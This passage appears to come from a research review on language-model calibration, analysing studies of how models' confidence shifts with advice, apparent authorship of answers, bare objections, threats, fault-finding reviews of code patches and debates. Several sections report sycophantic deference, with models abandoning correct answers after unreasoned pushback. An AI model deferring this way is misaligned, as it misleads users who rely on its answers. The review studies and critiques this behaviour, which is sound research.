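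Kumaran and colleagues invented the adviser and wrote its advice to fit each condition, regardless of which answer was correct. The experiment therefore tests whether a model gives advice the weight that the adviser's stated accuracy warrants, but it can't show whether advice helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers computed confidence from token probabilities after temperature scaling, and tracked confidence in the model's first choice even if it later switched.

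Their benchmark is Bayes' rule. If p is the initial confidence in the chosen option and r is the adviser's stated accuracy, the ideal confidence afterwards is

after opposing advice: p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

after agreeing advice: pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If a model is 80% confident and its adviser is right 70% of the time, opposing advice should lower the model's confidence to 63%, and agreeing advice should raise it to 90%. An ideal reasoner would therefore move 17 points after opposing advice and only 10 after agreeing advice, so a larger response to opposing advice is not in itself a bias.

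With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the benchmark after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. In the example, the first ratio would lower confidence from 80% to about 37%, so the model would switch answers. When its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma switched more often than not even if the opposing adviser was right only half the time. On two-option questions, such advice is no better than a coin flip and should be ignored.

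The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence was above or below the benchmark on average, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreeing | +5 | +9 |
| Opposing | −30 | +9 |

Showing Gemma its own answer gave it no new information about the city, but left it 21 points too confident. It also made Gemma less likely to change its answer. When given opposing advice, Gemma switched 85% of the time with its answer hidden and 39% with it shown. With the answer shown and no opposing advice, it never switched.

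Overreacting to opposing advice lowers a model's confidence and excessive attachment to its own answer raises it, so the two errors can cancel. The larger Gemma 3 27B made both errors, but its confidence after opposing advice with its answer shown was within one point of the benchmark. In GPT-4o, the overreaction outweighed the attachment, and confidence ended up 25 points too low. The benchmark is approximate because it treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's, while the prompt said that both had trained on the same data.

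### Whose answer it is

Welch and colleagues had found that a conclusion stated in the text makes the matching answer more probable, so Gemma might just have been copying the displayed answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with an easy task, picking the even number out of two. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced its right answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was displayed, so it was evidently still using the question.

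In another control, on the latitude questions, the model was told that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. Attachment disappeared, with the model changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing the same text made the model less likely to change the answer only when the text was presented as the model's own.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) found a similar ordering when models judged moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They planted a position the model had not favoured and varied who supposedly held it. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its original one in 91% of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was the user's, and 17% when it was another AI's. Further tests on four models traced the effect to the word "your". The effect was much weaker in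 newer models, and in GPT-5.4 the gap between its own supposed answer and another AI's was only 5 percentage points. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these results measure attachment to an answer rather than calibration.

### Confidence in the same answer from the model and from a user

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. They used six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For each multiple-choice question in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they placed each of the four options either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

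They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when it judged the answer, a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Extra confidence when the answer is the model's (points) | ECE, model's → user's | Brier, model's → user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
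| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Phrases | 26.8 | 0.501 → 0.240 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% comes from the phrases. The bias varied widely between models around these averages, from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B with phrases. It also appeared on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and MMLU questions without options, though it was usually smaller. In a check on GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the bias was between 8 and 22 points.

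Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the model's answer in a user message and asking for confidence there, which requires one extra call and no training. This does improve ECE, but the design makes the improvement easy to obtain. Only one option in four is right, and the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the options were in the model's turn, so almost anything that lowers confidence will reduce ECE. A constant 25% for every option would have a Brier score of 0.188, and of the three methods only the phrases beat it after the remedy, by 0.007.

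The paper does not report AUROC, but its separate plots for right and wrong options show no clear difference in how confidence changes, which suggests a mostly uniform shift. Most of the "own" answers were options the model would never have chosen, so the experiment manipulates apparent authorship. The wording also changed with the position, from "your answer" to "the answer", and some of the effect may come from the word "your", given what Wang and Koch found about it. Either explanation supports asking for confidence without reminding the model that the answer is its own.

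Attachment also affects whether models correct mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and counted how often 14 non-reasoning models still reached the right answer. On average, their success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own turn. But changing an error's apparent author doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, and models caught only 4% to 11% of the errors they had really made when those errors were moved to the user's message.

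### Bare challenges and threats

Some prompts try to reduce overconfidence by telling the model that it is probably wrong. They give no reason and, unlike self-critique prompts, don't ask the model to look for one. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, tested such a prompt on models that answer questions about images. After the model answered, they asked whether it was certain, with or without first saying "I don't think your answer is right". They measured how often the model was either certain and right or uncertain and wrong.

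The table gives that share for Qwen2.5-VL. The last column is the score the model would get by doubting every answer, calculated from its accuracy with the ordinary prompt.

| Questions | No challenge | Challenge | Doubting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn-VQA | 33% | 81% | 82% |
| Visual7W | 55% | 53% | 56% |
| MMMU Pro | 56% | 49% | 54% |

The large gain on Dyn-VQA is weak evidence for the challenge, because the model got only about 18% of those questions right, so doubting an answer was correct about 82% of the time. On the other two sets, where the model was right almost half the time, the challenge made its judgments worse. LLaVA-1.5, another model in the study, rejected all its answers when challenged. Its scores rose on all three sets, even though rejecting every answer does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

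Ding and colleagues also told models they would be punished for saying "certain" about a wrong answer. The results were mixed. On Dyn-VQA, DeepSeek-VL2 improved from 65% to 71%, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 76% to 71% and became more overconfident. The text-only Qwen2.5, given equivalent questions in words, followed the instruction well, and its "uncertain" replies rose from 79% to 96%. Its confident mistakes fell from 10% of all cases to 2%, but doubt about right answers rose from 17% to 27%, and its overall score fell from 73% to 71%.

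A penalty for errors should change whether a model risks answering, but not how likely it thinks its answer is to be right, because the penalty is not evidence about the answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found roughly this pattern for confidence on three sets of questions. As the stated penalty rose, mean verbalized confidence, ECE, the Brier score and the ranking of answers by confidence all stayed nearly the same, so raising the stakes this way neither harmed nor improved calibration.

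### Telling deference from better calibration

Deference, which researchers often call sycophancy, means giving way because someone objected, whether or not the objection contains a reason. If a developer's prompt objects to every answer, the objection is as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one. It is therefore as uninformative as the adviser with 50% accuracy, and by Bayes' rule the model's confidence should not change.

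If confidence falls anyway, an overconfident model's ECE will improve, as it did under prompt A in the worked example. But the size of the fall depends on how readily the model gives way, which has no necessary connection to how overconfident it was. The same prompt would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated an objection from the information that may come with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly, and then received one of several follow-up messages.

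| Follow-up | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in mean verbalized confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Agreement | 8 | 2 | −10 |
| Objection without a reason | 71 | 12 | −16 |
| A wrong answer, without an objection | 77 | 1 | −14 |
| The right answer, without an objection | 10 | 57 | −8 |

After the bare objection, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected most of its wrong ones, even without being told that it was wrong. Confidence fell by 10 points even when the user agreed, so most of the 16-point fall after an objection may not be due to the objection. Without a neutral follow-up for comparison, the whole fall would have been attributed to the objection. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed this consistent fall. In Phi-4, confidence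 rose after all four of the main follow-ups.

Tran also tested objections that proposed a wrong answer. ECE for verbalized confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375, but the model remained underconfident. Its mean confidence fell from 28% to 10%, while its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.729, but some of the answers had changed in between, so the two figures don't describe the same set of judgments.

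An objection that gives no reason can still improve accuracy if it makes the model work through the question again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on MMLU and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and accuracy changed little. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

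Lee derives a rule for when this pays. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak, so a challenge helps only if

a < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 76%, and the model's initial accuracy was 66%. The more accurate a model already is, the more correct answers a challenge puts at risk. But the objection may not have caused the gain. Lee's models gave their first answers without any reasoning, and the study has no condition in which they reasoned at the same length without being challenged.

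Separating deference from reconsideration takes objections of both kinds, empty and valid, and a record of whether each first answer was right. The accounts then predict different changes in confidence in the first answer:

| | Right answer, empty objection | Wrong answer, empty objection | Wrong answer, valid objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | Falls | Falls equally | Falls equally |
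| Genuine reconsideration | Little change | Falls somewhat | Falls sharply |
| Stubbornness | No change | No change | No change |

It would also be useful to test plausible but false objections to right answers, since a model might respond to anything that resembles an argument. The design also needs a neutral prompt that asks the model to check its answer and allows the same amount of reasoning.

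Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used a similar design but measured whether models changed their answers, not how confident they were. After a right answer, they suggested a wrong one without support. After a wrong answer, they provided a reference note containing evidence. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under unsupported pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B was much more selective, abandoning 17.1% and correcting 53.7%. Because the models received evidence only after wrong answers and unsupported suggestions only after right ones, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of evidence from the effect of having been wrong.

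Training a model to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers on a fact-checking task, it gave way 33 points less often but also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when given evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar link in recent commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections.

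Shapira and colleagues argue that such deference comes mostly from misjudging evidence, not from trying to please. Models followed false claims more often when the source was described as more accurate, and about as often whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. Deferring to objections is somewhat reasonable in ordinary conversation, since people presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. But a developer's prompt raises the same objection whether the answer is right or wrong, and the model has no information showing this.

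## Tests of self-critique and fault-finding reviews

A review prompt asks the model to look for evidence about its answer, which a bare objection does not. A neutral review prompt asks whether the work is correct, while a fault-finding prompt asks what is wrong with it. If fault-finding uncovers real mistakes, the model should lose confidence mostly in its wrong answers.

### Reviewing an AI agent's code

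Kaddour and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Of the three AI agents that attempted the tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that each attempt had succeeded. It could read the code but could not change it or see any test results.

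The researchers collected estimates before, during and after the work. Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. Afterward, an ordinary reviewer saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the probability that it was correct. A fault-finding reviewer saw the same patch but was told to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability.

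| Model and estimate | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, before the work | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GPT, ordinary review | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT, fault-finding review | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini, before the work | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini, ordinary review | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini, fault-finding review | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
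| Claude, before the work | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude, ordinary review | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude, fault-finding review | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

In ordinary reviews, GPT predicted success 73% of the time on average, about twice its actual rate. Fault-finding reviews reduced overconfidence and expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% probability of success, compared with 45% for fault-finding reviewers.

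The improvement started from very poor estimates. A reviewer that answered 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than every score in the table. Always answering with the model's actual success rate would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Anyone who knew roughly how often the agent succeeds would therefore get better estimates from that rate than from a fault-finding review.

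Fault-finding also took about twice as much work, averaging 23.4 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review. The experiment had no neutral review of the same length, so some of the benefit may have come from reading more of the code.

### What the reviewers found

One task involved a search identifier in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added one line that put the identifier on the list of fields the program fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer noted that the program handled similar identifiers the same way, and gave the patch an 85% chance of succeeding. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function, which builds the output, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

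The fault-finding review worked as it should here, because the reviewer found a specific defect that bore directly on whether the patch would pass and lowered its estimate for that reason. But finding problems isn't enough if the reviewer then dismisses them. In another example from the paper, the patch also failed, but the ordinary reviewer had given it a 92% chance of passing and the fault-finding reviewer had given it 85%. The fault-finding reviewer wrote that its minor concerns didn't affect the main use of the code.

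Seeing a finished patch can mislead a reviewer. For a task in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, because it would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed. In all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, although none of these differences was significant. *CALIBER* found the reverse, that confidence stated after answering was much more informative, but its models had been trained to state their confidence.

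The reviewers' overconfidence does not seem to come from favouring their own model's work. In a check on 25 tasks, both reviewers gave higher estimates to GPT's patches, which succeeded more often than Gemini's. GPT put the chance of success at an average of 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini put it at 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. Both reviewers were also overconfident about the other model's patches.

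### Measuring the shift on successes and failures

Kaddour and colleagues then tested whether fault-finding lowered estimates equally for patches that worked and patches that failed. For each task, they subtracted the fault-finding estimate from the ordinary one, then averaged the differences separately for each group. The calculation is simple because both reviewers judged the same patch, so accuracy could not change.

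| Model | Average drop on successes (points) | Average drop on failures (points) | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

Fault-finding review lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad patches, and AUROC did not improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, which widened the gap between the average estimates for good and bad patches by 13 points for Gemini and 8 for Claude. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude.

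The paper's conclusion that fault-finding gave "genuinely better signal" for Gemini and Claude is too strong, since neither difference was significant. Gemini had only 22 successful patches, and the 95% interval for Claude's AUROC after fault-finding runs from 0.51 to 0.76. The sample is too small to establish a useful effect in Gemini or Claude, or to rule one out in GPT.

If fault-finding reviews shift confidence uniformly, recalibrating the ordinary reviews should work at least as well. For GPT it worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01 after Platt scaling, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding reviews. But a low ECE doesn't make these estimates good, because when confidence barely separates successes from failures, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and nearly every patch gets a probability close to 35%.

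*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found this pattern in shorter programming tasks, using recalibration curves fitted on part of the data and tested on the rest. Recalibration greatly lowered Brier scores, but the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always predicting the average success rate, stayed near zero. The comparison with Platt scaling therefore shows that GPT's fault-finding reviews added little, but neither method solves the problem of spotting bad patches.

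Another result in Kaddour and colleagues seems to support fault-finding, but lower estimates alone could also explain it. Before the work, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed (counting any estimate above 50% as "yes") in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were right. With fault-finding, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were right. Per 100 tasks, correct agreements rose from about 11 to 17, while wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27. Most of the change is the loss of wrong agreements, which would also happen if every model lowered its estimates and some estimates fell below 50%.

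Combining estimates separates calibration from discrimination even more clearly. For GPT, taking the lower of the before-work estimate and the ordinary review gave better calibration than taking the higher (ECE 0.32 versus 0.44), but it ranked the patches less accurately (AUROC 0.57 versus 0.68). Claude showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the lower estimate and 0.65 for the higher.

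### Doubt during the work

The researchers also asked for estimates when the coding agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. The estimating agent reviewed the work so far, assessed whether the approach was sound and checked for signs of confusion.

| Model | Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
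| Claude | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

GPT's confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of its tasks, and Claude's fell in 97%. Kaddour and colleagues call this fall "cold feet" and describe the doubt as uninformative, because average confidence on tasks that would succeed stayed within five points of average confidence on tasks that would fail. Claude's doubt was slightly misleading, since its confidence dropped by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Only Gemini became better at ranking tasks as it saw more of the work, and the link between its falling confidence and failure wasn't significant.

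The paper describes fault-finding as the best-calibrated method, but some of the mid-task estimates had lower ECE, even though the doubt they expressed was barely related to the outcome. GPT's estimates had an ECE of 0.19 at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.30 for its fault-finding review. Claude's had an ECE of 0.19 halfway through, compared with 0.24 for its review.

### Reviewing a chain of thought

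Mei and colleagues tested reviews on question answering and called their procedure introspective uncertainty quantification. A reasoning model first answered a question and gave its confidence. A new session of the same model then read the reasoning and gave its own confidence in the original answer.

The review prompt had three versions. The neutral one asked the model to "think about the reasoning trace" and say how confident it was in the answer. A more critical version asked it to "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace". The most severe version kept that wording but withheld the confidence stated in the first session. The table shows how ECE changed on three difficult sets of questions, averaged over o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

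| Review prompt | GPQA (graduate science) | StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Find flaws, first confidence shown | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Find flaws, first confidence withheld | Lower | Slightly higher | Lower |

The neutral prompt raised average ECE slightly over the three sets, and both fault-finding prompts lowered it. The largest improvement was on SimpleQA, where every model got fewer than 40% of the questions right. A fault-finding prompt raised ECE only on StrategyQA, where the models were usually right. Lowering confidence across the board would produce this pattern, but Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC or separate the changes on right and wrong answers, so their results can't establish whether that is what happened.

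Reviews also affected models differently, which the averages don't show. They improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, and worsened Claude's, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share in almost every range below 80% fell. Mei and colleagues suggest on their project page that a review can make Claude needlessly conservative because it was already well calibrated. But the same page reports a rise in overconfidence, which this can't explain.

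### Confidence in individual reviews

Some of the examples that Mei and colleagues published show how the reviews went wrong. One question was about the products of two chemical reactions, another was about whether Sirius belongs to a constellation that represents an animal, and a third was about the month when a Pakistani minister made an announcement about trade with China.

| Question and model | First answer | First confidence | Neutral | Find flaws | Find flaws, confidence withheld |
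|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (GPQA), o3-mini | Wrong | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Chemistry, DeepSeek R1 | Wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Chemistry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrong | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sirius (StrategyQA), o3-mini | Right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sirius, DeepSeek R1 | Right | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Sirius, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Right | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
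| Minister (SimpleQA), DeepSeek R1 | Wrong | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Minister, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrong | 40% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

On the chemistry question, DeepSeek R1 got the first product right and the second wrong. In the most severe review, the reviewer found a mistaken step in the explanation of the first reaction and correctly noted that it didn't affect the first product. The reviewer found no serious flaw in the account of the second product, though, and gave 90% confidence. A reviewer may therefore find a real error and still miss the error that made the answer wrong.

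Claude found no significant flaw in its chemistry answer and became more confident. That isn't unreasonable in principle, because a search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a reviewer reports a serious flaw in a share d of wrong answers and, mistakenly, in a share f of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right change as follows:

flaw reported: new odds = old odds × f / d

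no flaw reported: new odds = old odds × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

With d = 50%, f = 10% and an initial confidence of 70%, a reported flaw should lower confidence to 32%, and a clean review should raise it to 81%. If d and f are equal, the review is uninformative and confidence should stay at 70% either way. Claude's rise in confidence would be justified only if it usually caught such mistakes, and it missed this one. The same formulas describe the opposite error of lowering confidence after every fault-finding review, even when the reviewer would report a flaw in almost any answer.

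The last row of the table points to a problem with the experiment. The reviewer complained that the reasoning gave no specific month. The first session had written its answer and confidence together on the last line, so withholding the confidence seems to have removed the answer too. If so, Claude's drop to 10% was partly a response to the missing answer, and not only an example of Mei and colleagues' argument that reviewers are more conservative when they can't see the first confidence. If this happened often, it would exaggerate the effect of the most severe prompt on short factual questions, where the answer may appear nowhere else.

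### Revising the answer and the confidence together

Mei and colleagues didn't let the reviewer change the answer because they wanted it to concentrate on the existing reasoning and were concerned that a model unsure of a fact would waver between alternatives. The self-critique prompt in *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead had a model reconsider the question, look for ambiguities and gaps in its reasoning, and then revise both its answer and its confidence. The table gives the results for two small models on multiple-choice facts (ComparisonQA), StrategyQA, and altered competition mathematics problems (MATH-Perturb).

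| Model and questions | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5, StrategyQA | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, StrategyQA | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
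| R1-Distill-Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

ECE rose in all six cases, accuracy never improved, and AUROC barely changed. Many of the changes are tiny, but none suggests that self-critique helped. In a wider test with four models and up to five rounds of critique, calibration worsened on factual questions and improved slightly on mathematics.

Whether critique raised or lowered confidence depended on the model. With each round, Llama became less confident and Qwen more confident on every set of questions that Zong and colleagues plotted. The confidence of the two reasoning models changed less, perhaps because they had already reconsidered their answers before the first critique.

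Critiques worked better when the critic knew the right answer. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4o compare a model's reasoning with a reference solution and explain whether its confidence was too high or too low. They then trained the model on about 2,000 of these critiques. On StrategyQA, ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.179 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.261 to 0.176 for R1-Distill-Qwen, and AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.07, respectively. Part of the improvement in ECE came from accuracy, which rose by four points for Qwen2.5 and eight for R1-Distill-Qwen. Training barely changed ECE on ComparisonQA, where the answer depends on recalling a fact and the reasoning contains little to critique.

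### Starting from a disagreement

A model that reviews a single answer often has no new information. Sampling several answers can provide some, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) bases its critique on such disagreements.

Mirror-Consistency builds on self-consistency, which takes the most common of many independent answers and uses its share of the votes as the confidence. Mirror-Consistency instead samples the answers one after another. Whenever a new answer differs from the majority so far, the model compares the two, works out why they differ, and adds a suggestion to a checklist for later attempts. The model never has to state a probability.

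Huang and colleagues compared the method with 20 independent samples, because its ten answers and nine comparisons take 19 calls to the model. They tested two older models on two sets of school mathematics problems.

| Model and questions | Share correct, independent → mirror | ECE, independent → mirror |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 85.4% → 86.7% | 0.081 → 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, SVAMP | 84.5% → 86.1% | 0.044 → 0.042 |
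| Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | 77.9% → 79.7% | 0.154 → 0.102 |
| Qwen-turbo, SVAMP | 79.1% → 83.0% | 0.196 → 0.103 |

ECE mostly improved by more than accuracy did, so better answers can't explain all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues also tried four other ways of turning the votes into a confidence, such as the gap between the top two answers. Across all five measures and both problem sets, Mirror-Consistency had the lower ECE in eight of ten comparisons for each model.

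These figures don't show whether the method also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A checklist could reduce agreement just by making later attempts differ from earlier ones, which would correct overconfidence without identifying the mistakes. Comparing it with a checklist of irrelevant suggestions would test this, as would reporting AUROC. The method's attempts also have to run in sequence, whereas independent samples can run at the same time.

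### Whether the two revisions should be separate

The evidence leans towards reviewing confidence before changing the answer. Fault-finding reviews that left the answer alone lowered ECE for all three coding models and two of the three reasoning models, while the combined critique usually raised it. But the studies also differ in other ways. Mei and colleagues used larger models and ran the review in a fresh session, while Zong and colleagues showed each model its own earlier replies, which may have made it more likely to stick to them. Mirror-Consistency is a counterexample, since it revised answers throughout and improved both accuracy and calibration.

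Separate steps have a clearer advantage for measurement. When the answer stays fixed, researchers can check a drop in confidence against whether that answer was right, as Kaddour and colleagues did. If the answer also changes, the two confidence figures refer to different claims, so a model that moves from 80% on one answer to 60% on another may have become more cautious or may have switched to an answer it considers weaker.

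When a reviewer finds a real bug, the result should be a new patch as well as a lower confidence estimate for the original. The 25% estimate in the OpenLibrary case applied to the patch with the missing field, so a repaired patch would need its own estimate. A sensible order is to rate the original answer, revise it if the rating is low or the flaw is specific, and have a fresh session rate the result. Each stage adds computation, and none of these studies compared this sequence with a single combined revision on the same model and questions.

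## Debates and discussions between models

When models exchange arguments, they can answer objections, point out each other's mistakes and change their answers. In a review, by contrast, the model that wrote the answer never replies to the reviewer. Researchers organise these exchanges in three main ways. In a debate with assigned sides, each model argues for its side whether or not it would have chosen it. In an open discussion, each model starts from its own answer and is free to switch. In a Delphi study, panel members make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise their estimates.

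Debates and discussions between models produce several answers to the same question, and voting or averaging can improve on a single answer without any discussion. To show that exchanging arguments helps, an experiment has to compare it with combining the same models' separate answers.

### Confidence in an assigned side

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After writing each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. It could read all earlier speeches, but not the one its opponent was writing at the same time. In other versions, each model debated a copy of itself.

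| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Final | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with each side's bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, after a statement that the odds were exactly even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' probabilities of winning should add up to 100%, and their mean should be 50%. Overconfidence can therefore be measured without knowing who won. In the debates between different models, the probabilities added up to about 167% by the end, so mean confidence was 33 points too high.

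In any single debate, both models might have had reason for optimism, because each had just written a speech that its opponent had not read. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far when they treat two bets above 75% in the same debate as logically impossible. Over many debates, though, well-calibrated bets would still average 50%.

The debaters may have grown more confident because they spent three speeches explaining why their side was right, just as the baseball fans who explained an Expos win grew more confident. But the study didn't test models that wrote three speeches without an opponent, so the rise could have come from a model's own arguments, from reading the other side's, or both.

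Two changes to the prompt reduced the rise in models' confidence. When the instructions told models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could win, mean confidence rose from 67.0% to 70.1%, about 3 points instead of 10 or 11. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when they actually faced a copy of themselves, limited the rise to 6.7 points. Neither prompt did much to reduce the models' initial overconfidence.

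These bets measure how strongly a model expected to win the debate, which is different from its confidence in a factual claim. The motions had no correct answers, and the prompts told the models to build a case and attack the opponent's, so a model could expect to win without believing its own side. The study also can't show whether more confident models won more often, because it lacked reliable verdicts.

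Assigning sides to models in a debate seems to harm accuracy when the question has a correct answer. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested a design in which one model had to oppose the other's answer and a moderator decided. This design was less accurate than open discussion in seven of eight comparisons. The opposing model gave wrong answers even to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

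### A separate judge

None of these studies measured whether a separate judge is better calibrated than the debaters. A judge has the built-in advantage that it can't favour both sides, because giving one side a 60% chance of being right means giving the other 40%. But its probabilities can still be too extreme, or unrelated to which side is right.

Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of AI models decide the debates between different models, but the verdicts were too inconsistent to use as a standard. Judges disagreed with each other, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) uses no judge, partly because earlier studies found that model judges tend to favour whoever speaks last.

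A useful test would take factual questions with known answers and record the judge's probability before and after it reads the debate. It would compare both figures with the debaters' probabilities and the average of their initial estimates.

### Confidence after agreement

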